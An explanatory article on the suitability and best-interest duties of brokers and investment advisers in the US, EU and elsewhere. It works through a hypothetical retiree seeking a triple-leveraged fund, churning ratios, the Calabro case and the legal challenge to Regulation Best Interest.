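# Suitability and best-interest duties of financial advisers when clients demand something else

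## Brokers, advisers and the kinds of client demand

Suitability and best-interest duties are legal obligations that apply to firms when they recommend investments. A suitability duty requires a firm to have a reasonable basis for believing that its recommendation fits the client's circumstances. A best-interest duty is stricter, requiring the firm to recommend what serves the client and not to put its own interests first. These duties mostly don't apply when a client picks a fund unaided and tells a firm to buy it, even if any competent adviser would have argued against the purchase. The same trade can therefore breach the rules if the firm recommended it but be ordinary business if the client chose it unaided.

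Several regulators write and enforce these duties. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes the federal rules for both brokers and advisers, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body overseen by the SEC, supervises brokers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets and enforces conduct rules for financial firms in the United Kingdom. In the European Union, national authorities supervise firms under common legislation, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issues guidelines to make their supervision consistent. Canada has provincial and territorial regulators instead of a single national one, and they coordinate through the Canadian Securities Administrators. Australia's regulator is the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC).

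### What the firms do and how they earn their money

A broker carries out clients' orders to buy and sell, and may also recommend investments. An investment adviser typically gives continuing advice and monitors how the client's investments perform. *Which Financial Professional is Best for You?*, an article Schock wrote before June 2020 as the SEC's director of investor education, gives rough prices for the two services. A client buying a $5,000 investment through a broker might pay a commission of $50 to $100, while a client with $50,000 at an adviser might pay 1.5 percent of the account, or $750, every year. These figures are dated, and many online brokers have since stopped charging commission on ordinary share trades. But a broker on commission still earns money when the client trades, while an adviser on an asset-based fee earns it for as long as the client's money stays in the account.

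Neither arrangement is cheaper for everybody. At Schock's prices, a client who invested $50,000 in ten purchases of $5,000 would pay the broker $500 to $1,000 once. If she then left the investments alone for ten years, an adviser would have charged her several times that, but would also have given her ten years of advice.

A self-directed platform is a website or app through which clients choose and place their own trades. In US law it is normally a broker that tries not to make recommendations. The SEC staff bulletin *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Conflicts of Interest* (2022) lists two sources of revenue that a platform can draw on without charging a visible commission. One is payment for order flow, where a trading firm pays the broker for sending it clients' orders. The other is the cash sweep, where the broker moves clients' idle cash into a deposit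 or fund that earns the broker money. A platform that depends on order flow earns more when its clients trade more, even if it never recommends a trade.

Suppose two funds would suit a client about equally well, but one pays the salesperson a $2,000 commission and the other $400, while leaving the money where it is pays nothing. The salesperson then has a reason to prefer the first fund to the second, and either fund to no trade. This can affect even an honest salesperson's advice. The SEC's staff define a conflict of interest as an interest that might tilt advice "consciously or unconsciously", and say that all brokers and advisers have some conflicts. An asset-based fee removes the reward for needless trading but creates a different conflict, since an adviser who earns a percentage of the account has a reason to discourage the client from withdrawing money, even to pay off a debt.

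Some firms and people act as both brokers and advisers, which makes it harder for clients to know which incentives they face. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Choice of Financial Adviser Can Dramatically Affect Retirement Savings* (2022) warns that professionals registered as both may use the broker's role to sell clients products they do not need. In RAND's *Investment Advisers and Broker-Dealers*, an older study of the US industry, many survey respondents and focus-group participants did not understand how the two differed. Under the US best-interest rule for brokers, the SEC now presumes a violation when a broker that is not also a registered adviser puts "adviser" in its name or title, according to the agency's guide for small firms, *Regulation Best Interest* (2019).

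The European Commission proposed banning commissions where a firm merely executes a client's order, but negotiators later dropped the ban. On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament unexpectedly rejected the negotiated directive by 300 votes to 286, although it approved a companion regulation on product information sheets in a separate vote. dpa-AFX's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026) quotes opposing objections from a leading German Social Democrat, who regretted the missing ban, and a Bavarian conservative, who complained of ever more layers of regulation. The law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) notes that the directive would also have changed the suitability rules and the lighter check that applies when a firm gives no advice. Parliament can still amend the text and vote again, and the existing rules apply in the meantime.

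### An invented client and her fund

A hypothetical client helps show how the rules differ. She is 67, retired and living off $300,000 in savings. She wants to put half of that into a fund that returns three times an index's daily move.

A fund that aims to triple an index's daily return resets its exposure at the end of each trading day, so the target doesn't apply to returns over a month or a year. FINRA's *The Lowdown on Leveraged and Inverse Exchange-Traded Products* gives a two-day example of a fund that doubles the daily move. The index falls 10 percent, from 100 to 90, then rises 10 percent, to 99. The fund falls 20 percent, from $100 to $80, then rises 20 percent, to $96. The fund met its target on both days but lost 4 percent overall, while the index lost 1 percent.

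If the index falls by a fraction *x* one day and rises by *x* the next, it ends at (1 − *x*)(1 + *x*) = 1 − *x*² of its starting value. A fund with daily leverage *L* ends at 1 − *L*²*x*². The loss grows with the square of the leverage, so a doubling fund loses four times as much as the index over the two days and a tripling fund loses nine times as much. With the same 10 percent moves, the retired client's $150,000 in a tripling fund would drop to $105,000 and recover to $136,500.

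Compounding can also work in her favour. Before costs, which tend to be higher for the tripling fund than for an ordinary index fund, two successive rises of 10 percent lift the index by 21 percent and the tripling fund by 69 percent, more than three times as much. She could therefore make money if the index rises without too much back and forth, but with too much of it, she could lose money even if the index rises.

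The SEC's *Leveraged and Inverse ETFs*, a bulletin for individual investors, describes a real fund that sought three times an index's daily return. Over four months the fund fell 53 percent while the index gained around 8 percent. The staff presumably picked a bad period to make their point, so the example should not be read as a forecast. Still, a loss of that size would cost the retired client $79,500 and leave her with $220,500 before she had paid any bills. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 09-31*, issued in 2009, told brokers that leveraged funds with a daily reset "typically are unsuitable" for ordinary investors who plan to hold them for more than one trading day. The notice guides firms on what they sell and recommend, but it does not forbid anyone to buy these funds.

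### Four ways she might come to make the trade

In the simplest situation, she asks a firm what to do with the $150,000, and the firm answers. If the answer is a recommendation, the suitability and best-interest duties apply to it. The SEC has no bright-line definition of a recommendation, but it considers whether a communication could reasonably be viewed as a "call to action" and would reasonably influence the client to trade. The more closely the firm tailors a message to her, the more likely it is to count. If a broker has agreed to review her account every quarter, does the review and says nothing, the SEC treats the silence as an implicit recommendation to hold what she has.

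She might instead place an unsolicited order, buying the fund through a platform or by telephoning a broker without asking for advice. The US best-interest rule for brokers would not apply, because it covers only recommendations. In the EU, Article 25 of MiFID II, the main investment-services directive, normally requires a firm that gives no advice to ask about the client's knowledge and experience and to warn her if the product seems inappropriate. This is called the appropriateness test, and ESMA reproduces the article in its online rulebook. The firm may skip the test for ordinary listed shares and some other simple products, provided that the client took the initiative and the firm has told her it will not assess appropriateness.

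A client who asks for advice, hears that a fund does not suit her, and wants it anyway is called an insistent client. Her case is awkward because the firm has given advice, so her order is not unprompted, but the trade is not the one the firm recommended. European officials addressed the case in a question and answer of October 2016, which Better Regulation's *Transactions on unsuitable products* (2016) reproduces. The answer starts from the principle that a firm giving advice may recommend only what is suitable. Whether the firm may then carry out an order it has advised against is a separate question, and the rules on it differ between countries.

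The firm still has its own incentives when a client insists. If the retired client had all her savings with an adviser at Schock's 1.5 percent, moving $150,000 to a platform would cost that adviser $2,250 a year in fees. The adviser may be right about the fund and still have a financial interest in the outcome of the argument. The adviser may also be tempted to give in and buy the fund for her to keep the account.

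Finally, she might give a firm discretion, meaning authority to choose trades without asking her about each one. The firm must then decide whether to buy the fund for her, and there may be no order from her at all. MiFID II requires the same full suitability check for this service as for advice. In the United States, the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) ties the adviser's obligations to the functions it has agreed to take on, and they are broad when it manages a retail client's whole portfolio. The adviser and client can agree to narrow the adviser's role, after full disclosure and with the client's informed consent, but they cannot waive the fiduciary duty (the duty of care and loyalty that comes with looking after another person's affairs). An adviser with an ongoing role also has duties after the purchase. The SEC expects it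 to monitor a leveraged fund daily, even if the fund was in the retail client's best interest at the outset. The US rule for brokers, by contrast, imposes no general duty to monitor an account.

### Order, goal and capacity

People who argue about whether a firm "did what the client wanted" often confuse the client's order, her goal and her capacity for loss. The order is the trade she asks for, here $150,000 of the tripling fund. The goal is what she says the money is for, here living costs. Her capacity for loss is how much her finances can bear to lose, which is small for a retiree who lives off her savings.

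Capacity differs from risk tolerance, which is the client's willingness to take losses. The EU's detailed rules, under the heading *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, treat the two separately. A recommended trade must meet the client's objectives, including her risk tolerance, and she must be financially able to bear the risks and have the experience and knowledge to understand them. If the retired client had spent her career trading derivatives and stayed calm through market crashes, she would understand the fund and might be willing to see it halve, but she would still have only $300,000 to live on.

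A client's order, her goal and her capacity for loss can conflict with one another. If she wants the savings to cover her bills for the next twenty years, her order conflicts with her goal. If she wants to double the money quickly and leave it to her grandchildren, the order fits the goal reasonably well, but she can't afford the possible loss. A client with $5 million who also wanted to cover her bills for twenty years could easily afford to lose $150,000, but the fund would still be a strange way to pursue that goal.

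Goals are also the easiest of the three to change by talking. The SEC says that leveraged products may not be in a retail client's best interest "absent an identified, short-term, client-specific trading objective". A client who says she plans to hold the fund for two days has arguably supplied one. The same document describes the fiduciary's task as adopting the client's "goals, objectives, or ends". On one reading, the client sets her own ends, which can include gambling with half her savings. On another, her order is only evidence of her ends, and fairly weak evidence if she has also said that she needs the money to live on. The second reading seems closer to the text, since the SEC also tells advisers to consider whether clients "can and are willing" to tolerate an investment's risks. A client can declare her willingness on the spot, but how much she can afford to lose depends on her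 accounts.

The rules differ in what they protect. A firm that gives advice or holds discretion must consider the client's goal and capacity together. When a firm only executes orders, the law mostly protects the client's order. This is defensible, because a platform may see only one of a client's several accounts, and an adult who has not asked for advice can reasonably resent questions about her household budget. But her loss is the same size whether or not she received advice. The European appropriateness test lies somewhere between these approaches and protects the client's understanding. ESMA's *MiFID II supervisory briefing on appropriateness* (2019) presents it as protection for investors who use "non-advised" services, and its questions concern knowledge and experience. The former derivatives trader would pass easily, because the test does not cover what she lives on.

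## How a suitability check works

A firm that recommends an investment has to learn about the client, understand the product, judge whether the two fit, and be able to explain its reasons later. The main US rule, FINRA's Rule 2111 (*Suitability*), requires a broker to have "a reasonable basis to believe" that a recommended trade or strategy suits the customer, given what the broker could learn through reasonable diligence. FINRA judges a recommendation as of the day the broker made it, not by how the investment later performs.

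Since June 2020, Rule 2111 has not applied to recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI), the SEC's best-interest rule for brokers with retail customers. Reg BI would cover the retired client with $300,000, and Rule 2111 now matters mostly for institutions and businesses. But Rule 2111 is still the easiest place to learn how the check works, because Reg BI's care obligation keeps the older rule's three tests and builds on them. FINRA began a broad review of its rulebook in spring 2025, so the wording of Rule 2111 may change (FINRA, 2025).

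The check comes from two earlier rules. An early suitability rule of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), one of the two bodies that merged into FINRA, required brokers to have reasonable grounds for a recommendation, based on whatever the customer had chosen to disclose. The New York Stock Exchange's know-your-customer rule required firms to learn the essential facts about every customer, including those who never asked for a recommendation. FINRA still has a know-your-customer rule separate from Rule 2111.

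### Collecting the client profile

Rule 2111 lists nine items that a broker should normally ask about: age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, investment objectives, investment experience, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance. The broker must also consider anything else the client discloses in connection with the recommendation. Rule 2111 added age, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance to the list when it replaced the NASD's rule in 2012.

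Liquidity needs are the client's need to turn investments into cash quickly without a large loss. The retired client could sell her tripling fund on any trading day, so it is liquid in the ordinary sense, but she might have to sell after a fall to pay her electricity bill. FINRA warns in its guidance on the rule that a liquid product can still be too complex or risky for a client. Her time horizon of twenty years is usually long enough to wait out a bad market, but she will be drawing on the money throughout.

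A broker ordinarily shows enough diligence by asking the client for information, and may generally rely on her answers unless the questions were confusing or misleading, she shows clear signs of diminished mental capacity, or other red flags suggest the information may be wrong. If she refuses to say what she owns elsewhere, the broker may not guess, but can still make a recommendation if the remaining facts support it. A broker can also decide not to ask about an item, such as the age of a client that is a company, but must record a specific reason for thinking it irrelevant.

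Other investments matter because a purchase that is reckless in one portfolio can be trivial in another. If the retired client had another $3 million at a bank, $150,000 in the tripling fund would be less than 5 percent of her wealth. FINRA allows a broker to judge a recommendation against the client's whole portfolio, including money at other firms, if the broker knows what is in it and the client agrees to this. The client may also keep separate accounts with separate profiles, perhaps one for living costs and a small one for speculation. The firm then can't use the speculative account's profile to justify a purchase in the living-costs account.

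### Understanding the product

Under the reasonable-basis test, a recommendation must be suitable for at least some investors, and the broker must understand the product's risks and rewards. A broker who doesn't understand them breaks the rule even if the product would suit many people or the firm's product committee has approved it.

A federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, had imposed much the same duty decades earlier in a fraud case, *Hanly v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1969). Five salesmen had recommended shares in U.S. Sonics, an electronics company that was insolvent. One told customers that U.S. Sonics would make Xerox look like a standstill. The salesmen argued that they had at most been optimistic in good faith, but the court upheld the SEC's order barring all five from the industry, one of them for only 60 days. The court held that a salesman who recommends a security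 implies that he has investigated it. He must have an "adequate and reasonable basis" for the recommendation, and he should tell the customer if he lacks essential information. The court also refused to lower the standard for sophisticated customers.

*Hanly* concerned what the salesmen knew and disclosed about the company, not whether the shares suited anyone's finances. But its reasoning also applies to products whose risks lie in their design. A broker could know every company in a leveraged fund's index and still misunderstand the fund.

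Suppose the index rises 10 percent on Monday, from 100 to 110, and falls back to 100 on Tuesday. Tuesday's fall is 10/110, or about 9.1 percent, because it starts from a higher level. A fund that triples the daily move gains 30 percent on Monday and loses about 27.3 percent on Tuesday, which leaves 1.30 × 0.727, or about 94.5 percent, of the client's money. The index is back at 100, but the fund is down about 5.5 percent before fees, a loss of about $8,200 on the retired client's $150,000.

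For a rise of a fraction *x* followed by a fall back to the start, a fund with daily leverage *L* ends at

1 − *L*(*L* − 1)*x*² / (1 + *x*)

of its starting value. With *L* = 1, an ordinary index fund, the loss is zero. With *L* = 2 it is about 1.8 percent in this example, and with *L* = 3 it is three times that. The fund has to buy more exposure after a rise and shed exposure after a fall to keep its leverage constant, so in a market that goes back and forth it keeps buying high and selling low.

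A broad index very rarely moves 10 percent in a day. With moves of 1 percent, the tripling fund loses only about 0.06 percent per round trip, which a client would hardly notice. But a trading year of 250 days has room for 125 such round trips, and over all of them the fund would lose about 7 percent even though the index ended the year where it started.

The tripling fund can pass the reasonable-basis test because a trader who wants exposure for one day, watches the position and can afford the loss may have a use for it. But a broker who believes the fund triples the index's annual return would fail the test even when recommending it to that trader.

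### Matching the product to the client

The customer-specific test compares the product with the client's profile. Rule 2111 separately prohibits a broker from recommending a purchase or strategy without a reasonable basis to believe that the client has the financial ability to meet the commitment. The retired client, who lives off her savings, seems unlikely to pass this second test.

A broker who told the client to keep a triple-leveraged fund she already owned would have to run the same check, because Rule 2111 covers explicit recommendations to hold, whether or not the broker recommended the original purchase. FINRA says a firm may want to document such advice for certain holdings, such as leveraged funds because of their daily reset.

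A client's eagerness to take risks counts in a suitability check, because her profile includes both her objectives and her risk tolerance. A client who wants growth can suitably receive riskier recommendations than one who wants income. But FINRA's guidance defines risk tolerance as the "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for greater potential returns. Eagerness shows that she is willing to lose money, but it doesn't change how much she can afford to lose.

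The guidance also cites disciplinary cases in which brokers pointed out that the client had accepted the recommendation. In one, the SEC held that recommendations are "not suitable merely because the customer acquiesces in [them]". If consent were enough, a broker could pitch any product and make it suitable by describing its upside persuasively. Rule 2111 also bars brokers from disclaiming their responsibilities, so a signed waiver would not release the firm from its duty over its own recommendation.

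The customer-specific test is easier to meet for institutional accounts, which generally belong to owners with at least $50 million in assets. A broker meets it if the broker reasonably believes that the client can evaluate the risks independently, and if the client affirmatively indicates that it is exercising its own judgment. The broker must still understand the product and must not recommend too much trading.

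### When a series of trades is too much

The quantitative test requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a series of recommended trades, taken together, is not excessive for this client. Each recommendation might pass when viewed alone, but a broker on commission could recommend a sensible share every week, sell the previous week's share to pay for it, and gradually use up the account in charges. FINRA's older guidance applied the test only to brokers who controlled the account, formally or in practice, but the current text of Rule 2111 has no such condition.

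Regulators use two ratios to measure trading. Brown (1996), in *Churning*, gives both formulas, where *N* is the number of months under review and equity means what the client would have left after selling everything and repaying any loans:

Turnover = (total purchases × 12) / (average equity × *N*)

Cost-to-equity = (total costs × 12) / (average equity × *N*)

Suppose an account has average equity of $100,000, and over a year the broker buys $800,000 of securities and the client pays $24,000 in commissions and other charges. The turnover is 8, so the broker has in effect replaced the whole portfolio eight times. The cost-to-equity ratio is 24 percent, so the investments must earn 24 percent for the client to break even. If they earned 12 percent, Brown's figure for the long-run average annual return on US shares, the client would still lose about 12 percent of her money.

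Both figures are above the usual guideposts. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ralph Calabro, Jason Konner, and Dimitrios Koutsoubos* (2015) states that a turnover of 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20 percent "generally indicates that excessive trading has occurred", quoting the agency's earlier opinion in *Daniel Richard Howard* (2002).

Brown traces the turnover threshold of 6 to a 1967 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, which surveyed SEC cases and concluded that a complete turnover more than once every two months, or six times a year, was likely to be labelled excessive. In *Samuel Mihara v. Dean Witter & Co., Inc. & George Gracis* (1980), the Ninth Circuit repeated the number but conceded that there was "no clear line of demarcation". A lawyer named Goldberg later turned the case law into a scale on which a turnover above 2 suggests active trading, 4 raises a presumption of excessive trading,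 and anything above 6 is conclusive.

The 20 percent figure has less precedent behind it. In 1996, Brown could still find none for how high costs must be before trading is excessive. He proposed 12 percent, reasoning that an account whose costs exceed the average return on shares can't be expected to make money consistently. Under FINRA's guidance, ratios above 12 percent are very strong evidence of excessive trading. In *Churning Revisited*, McCann and Luo set a much lower threshold for share portfolios, at 4 or 5 percent. They are litigation consultants, and a low threshold would help investors who sue, but 4 percent a year is a high cost for any ordinary share portfolio.

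Staying below either guidepost does not guarantee that a broker is in the clear. The broker Richard Cody made 140 trades in one client's retirement account in a year. In its case against him, the SEC relied on a turnover of 3 and found a cost-to-equity ratio of 8.7 percent excessive.

Costs measure harm better than turnover does. Brown calculated both ratios for 23 disputed accounts and found that turnover explained only about half of the variation in costs, because brokers charged much more for some products than for others. One full turnover cost between 2.0 and 7.4 percent of equity, so a turnover of 4 could cost a client anywhere from 8 to nearly 30 percent of equity a year. The owners of these accounts had alleged abuse, so the figures say little about ordinary brokerage, but in any sample, turnover leaves out what each trade costs. On a platform that charges no commission, a turnover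 of 8 might cost a client fairly little apart from taxes and the gap between buying and selling prices.

### A professor's account form

The account in the Calabro case closely resembled the one in the worked example. Its owner, Dudley Wayne Williams, was a retired professor who opened it at age 70 and had held his previous investments for ten years on average. Over twelve months in 2008 and 2009, his broker, Ralph Calabro, made 271 trades for him, many of them bets on falling prices. The SEC accepted an expert's calculation that the account had a turnover of 8 and a cost-to-equity ratio of 22.9 percent. Williams paid $297,515 in commissions and fees while his account fell from about $2 million to about $550,000, mostly through trading losses.

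Calabro's defence was that Williams had wanted to speculate. The account application supported this, listing "Speculation" first among the investment objectives and the risk tolerance as "Aggressive". Calabro admitted filling in those parts but said he had done so before Williams signed. Williams testified that they were blank when he signed, and that he would have put preservation of capital first. The SEC believed Williams. It also held that even if he had signed a form stating a preference for speculation, that would not have been decisive, because his age, retirement and investing history all weighed against it.

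Calabro also disputed the arithmetic. He wanted to divide by the account's starting value instead of its average value, which was lower because the account lost most of its money during the period. His method reduced the turnover to 5.4 and the cost ratio to 18.7 percent, just under both guideposts. The SEC replied that a broker should not get a more lenient formula because he lost his client's money, and that it had previously found trading excessive at lower levels.

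Calabro was charged with churning, a form of fraud, so the SEC had to show that he controlled the account, traded too much, and acted at least recklessly. The quantitative suitability test doesn't require proof of fraudulent intent. Even a client who wants to speculate has little reason to want costs of 23 percent, because they reduce any gains.

### Weaknesses of risk questionnaires

Many firms collect the profile with a form or a scored questionnaire. The crudest weakness, which Williams's form illustrates, is that someone with an interest in the answers may be filling them in. Brown also found that firms' forms in his day used widely varying categories, from "safety and income" to "aggressive growth", and that clients often ticked several that conflicted. FINRA expects a firm to resolve such conflicts by clarifying what the client intends, so someone has to notice them and talk to the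 client.

A scored questionnaire can hide a conflict between a client's attitude to risk and her finances, because it averages her answers. A firm might ask ten questions, eight about attitudes and two about finances, each scored from 1 for cautious to 5 for bold. If the retired client feels bold and answers honestly, she scores 5 on each of the eight and 1 on each of the two. Her average is 4.2, and the firm classifies her as an aggressive investor. The two answers that should have ruled out the tripling fund lowered her score by less than a point. Adding more questions about attitudes would raise her average further.

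The obvious fix is to score a client's willingness and capacity to take risk separately and use the lower score as the limit. This would fit Rule 2111, which makes financial ability a requirement separate from the rest of the profile, but FINRA doesn't prescribe it. Firms may use their own methods and terms, and may even include risk tolerance in the investment objectives without labelling it. FINRA's definition of risk tolerance also combines ability and willingness in one phrase, which probably doesn't help firms keep them separate.

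A client's answers can also become out of date. Where a broker has to make suitability judgments, SEC record-keeping rules generally require it to send the client her account record for checking within 30 days of opening the account, and then at least once every 36 months. She could retire, divorce or fall ill between checks. The broker must take account of such a change if she mentions it in connection with a recommendation, but she may not realise that it matters.

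### Recording the reasons

Rule 2111 has no explicit documentation requirement except the duty to explain why an item of the client's profile was irrelevant. FINRA lets firms document more when the risk is greater. Recommending shares in a large, established company usually needs no written justification. Recommending a complex or risky product usually does, and a triple-leveraged fund for a retiree would surely qualify. A useful record would explain why the broker thought the fund served the retiree's stated goal and why she could bear the loss. A note saying "Client comfortable with risk" would cover only her willingness to take the risk. FINRA adds that documentation does not cure an unsuitable recommendation.

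### The European version

Article 25(2) of MiFID II requires a similar assessment when a firm gives advice or manages a portfolio. The firm must obtain information about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses), and objectives (including risk tolerance). These categories include most of the items on FINRA's list, but MiFID II treats ability to bear losses separately from risk tolerance, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other.

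The EU rules are also stricter about missing answers. A US broker whose client withholds something may proceed if the remaining facts are sufficient. Under the EU's detailed rules, a firm that has not obtained the information required by Article 25(2) may not make a recommendation. Both systems leave room to argue about how much information is necessary for a given product, so they may differ less in practice than on paper. An EU firm advising a retail client must also give her a written statement of how the advice fits her objectives and circumstances, normally before the trade, whereas Rule 2111 lets the firm keep the broker's reasons in its own files.

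Under the EU rules, a firm that advises a retail client to switch from one investment to another must analyse the costs and benefits and be able to demonstrate that the benefits are greater. The rules have no counterpart to the guideposts of 6 and 20 percent for repeated trading. A broker who turned over a portfolio eight times in a year would have to justify each switch, and even one would be difficult to justify if each turnover cost 3 percent of the account.

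## From suitability to best interest

A suitability check compares one recommendation with one client. If ten funds on a firm's list all fit her, the text of Rule 2111 doesn't require the broker to find out which is cheapest. When the SEC adopted Reg BI in June 2019, it cited concerns that the existing rules did not require a broker's recommendation to be in the client's best interest. The proposal had drawn more than 6,000 comment letters, about half of them unique, and many people wanted to know what "best interest" would mean. The final rule doesn't define it. A broker satisfies the general duty only by meeting four narrower obligations, which concern disclosure, care, conflicts of interest and compliance.

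Reg BI protects any natural person who uses a recommendation mainly for personal, family or household purposes, regardless of wealth. Someone with $60 million is a retail customer under Reg BI, even though Rule 2111 would treat her as an institution.

### Disclosure and care

The broker must give the client the material facts about their relationship and any conflicts of interest, normally in writing, before or when it makes a recommendation. She should learn that the firm is acting as a broker, what fees and costs apply, whether it limits the products it recommends, and whether anyone will monitor her account. The SEC lets firms describe costs in standard ranges of dollars or percentages. A fund's exact charges can come later, in its prospectus, which in some cases reaches the client after the trade. So a client could know that the firm's funds carry sales charges of up to 5 percent without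 noticing that hers is one of the expensive ones.

The SEC states that disclosure alone is not enough to comply with the best-interest duty. A broker can't make a poor recommendation acceptable by accurately describing its faults.

The care obligation adds a product's costs to the factors considered under the three suitability tests. The broker must understand these costs, along with the product's risks and rewards, and weigh them all against the client's profile. The broker must also have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation does not put the broker's interest ahead of the client's. The SEC expects brokers to consider reasonably available alternatives that their own firm offers, but they need not examine every possible one. A sensible review will be shorter for a plain share purchase than for a complicated note.

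### Two funds that both fit

Suppose the retired client gives up on the tripling fund and asks her broker for a steadier investment for the $150,000. The firm sells two funds that suit her, and they hold nearly the same mix of shares and bonds. One has no sales charge and costs 0.2 percent a year. The other charges 4 percent at purchase, or $6,000, and then costs 0.9 percent a year.

If a client invests *P*, pays a fraction *s* at purchase and a fraction *f* each year, and the fund's holdings return *r* a year before costs, then after *t* years she has

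*P*(1 − *s*)[(1 + *r*)(1 − *f*)]ᵗ

With returns of 5 percent a year and no withdrawals, the cheaper fund would be worth about $239,500 after ten years and the more expensive one about $214,300. The more expensive fund would leave her with about 10.5 percent less money whether markets rise or fall, because dividing one result by the other cancels the assumed return, *r*.

Under Reg BI, a broker who recommends the more expensive fund needs to be able to explain what the client gets for the extra $25,200. It isn't enough that both funds are suitable. The rule does not require a broker to recommend the cheapest product, because cost is only one factor. If the more expensive fund held safer bonds and the client badly needed stability, the broker might have a reasonable case for it. But the two funds have nearly identical holdings, so it is hard to see how the broker could justify the extra cost.

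The comparison gets much weaker if the firm doesn't sell the cheaper fund. The SEC's guide for small firms refers to alternatives offered by "your broker-dealer", so the broker need not search the rest of the market. A majority of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee had asked for a stricter formula, under which brokers and advisers would recommend what they reasonably believed to be the best of the options available to them. Even that formula would have covered only the products the firm offers. Two clients with the same finances can therefore receive different recommendations from two brokers who both comply, because one firm has a better selection.

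The same limit affects the choice of account. When professionals registered as both brokers and advisers recommend an account as brokers, they must consider both the brokerage and the advisory accounts on offer. Those registered only as brokers need consider only brokerage accounts, but they must still have a reasonable basis for believing that the account they recommend is in the client's best interest.

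### Conflicts and compliance

The conflict of interest obligation falls on the firm instead of the individual salesperson. A firm must have and enforce written policies to identify its conflicts and at least disclose them. The SEC decided that disclosure was not enough for some conflicts, so firms must mitigate or eliminate those. They must mitigate incentives that could lead a salesperson to put his own or the firm's interest ahead of the customer's, and prevent a limited product list from having that effect. They must eliminate sales contests, quotas, bonuses and non-cash rewards tied to selling particular securities, or types of securities, within a limited period.

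Ordinary commissions remain legal under these rules. In the two-fund example, the firm may keep selling the fund with the $6,000 charge, but it must address the salesperson's temptation to favor that fund. It could pay him the same amount for either fund or have a supervisor review sales of the more expensive one. Offering a trip to Hawaii to whoever sells the most of that fund by the end of June would be illegal.

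Reg BI's compliance obligation requires firms to have policies and procedures designed to achieve compliance with the whole rule. A regulator can therefore act against a firm whose procedures are a copied template, even before anyone finds a client who lost money. But Reg BI, like Rule 2111, does not generally require a broker to write down why each recommendation was in the client's best interest, so the file may look the same whether the broker had a reason to reject a cheaper fund or never looked at it.

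### The adviser's fiduciary duty

Investment advisers owed a stricter duty long before Reg BI. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the US Supreme Court considered an adviser that bought shares shortly before recommending them in its newsletter, then sold them when the recommendation pushed up the price. The Court read the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as recognising the fiduciary nature of the advisory relationship. It held that the SEC could obtain an order making the adviser disclose the practice without proving that the adviser had meant to harm anyone or that subscribers had lost money. Even if the recommendations were good, subscribers were entitled to know that the adviser had a reason of its own for making them.

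The SEC's 2019 interpretation divides the fiduciary duty into care and loyalty. Care includes giving advice in the client's best interest, seeking best execution when the adviser chooses the broker, and monitoring over the course of the relationship. Loyalty requires the adviser to eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. If the retired client's circumstances changed two years after the purchase, the duty to monitor would require an adviser managing her portfolio to reconsider the fund, while a broker who had not agreed to monitor her account would not have to.

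In some respects, Reg BI is stricter than the adviser's duty. Informed consent can resolve many of an adviser's conflicts, while Reg BI bans time-limited sales contests whatever the client thinks of them. A fiduciary can also be expensive. Suppose an adviser puts the $150,000 in the cheaper fund and charges 1.5 percent a year, the rate in Schock's example. After ten years at the same 5 percent return, the client would have about $205,900, compared with $214,300 from the broker's more expensive fund. The broker's option leaves her with more money if she stays invested for longer than about five years.

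The SEC relied on this kind of comparison when it chose to keep commissions, and added that a client with modest savings may not meet an adviser's minimum. The comparison is fair but omits a third option. The client would do better than under either arrangement if she bought the cheaper fund without paying an adviser, though nobody earns much for telling her so. The adviser's fee might still be worth paying if the adviser kept her from returning to the tripling fund.

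### Whether Reg BI is suitability under another name

Critics of Reg BI, including consumer groups, fee-only advisers and several state governments, argued that it gave a more flattering name to much the same duty brokers already had. The name could harm clients who took "best interest" to mean that a broker owed them the same duty as an adviser. The majority of the Investor Advisory Committee asked the SEC to call the obligation "the fiduciary duty that it is", with details that would vary by business model. The SEC declined and described the rule as drawing on fiduciary principles. It did accept other parts of the committee's advice, extending the rule to rollovers, recommendations of account types, and cases where a broker says nothing after an agreed account review.

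FINRA's own history supports the critics. Its 2012 guidance on suitability told brokers to make only recommendations consistent with the customer's best interests, and not to put their own interests first. In 2005 FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, fined three firms over recommendations of fund share classes that could cost clients more than another class of the same fund. A broker who recommended the more expensive of the two funds in the example might therefore have been disciplined even before 2020. But the older duty rested on guidance and case law about a rule that did not mention cost, while Reg BI puts the duty in a federal regulation. The SEC can enforce that regulation directly, without proving the fraudulent intent or recklessness it had to show in the Calabro churning case.

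The association of fee-only advisers XY Planning Network and an advisory firm challenged the SEC's best-interest rule in court, and a group of states brought a parallel challenge. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had authorised the SEC to hold brokers to the same standard as advisers, and the challengers argued that the SEC therefore could not adopt a weaker rule. In *XY Planning Network v. SEC* (2020), the Second Circuit disagreed, holding that Congress had also given the SEC a broader power that it was free to use. The court also found that the SEC had adequately explained its choice.

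The court let the advisory firm sue because Reg BI's name might make it harder for the firm to attract clients by advertising its higher standard, but this competitive effect did not make the rule unlawful. The decision settles the SEC's authority to adopt the rule and leaves open whether the rule protects clients well enough.

Enforcement cases give some support to each side. The SEC's first court case under Reg BI, filed in June 2022, accused Western International Securities and five of its brokers of recommending risky, illiquid bonds to retirees and other retail clients. The agency alleged that the brokers had not understood the bonds and had recommended them to clients they did not suit. Rule 2111 also prohibits both, so cases like this one support the critics.

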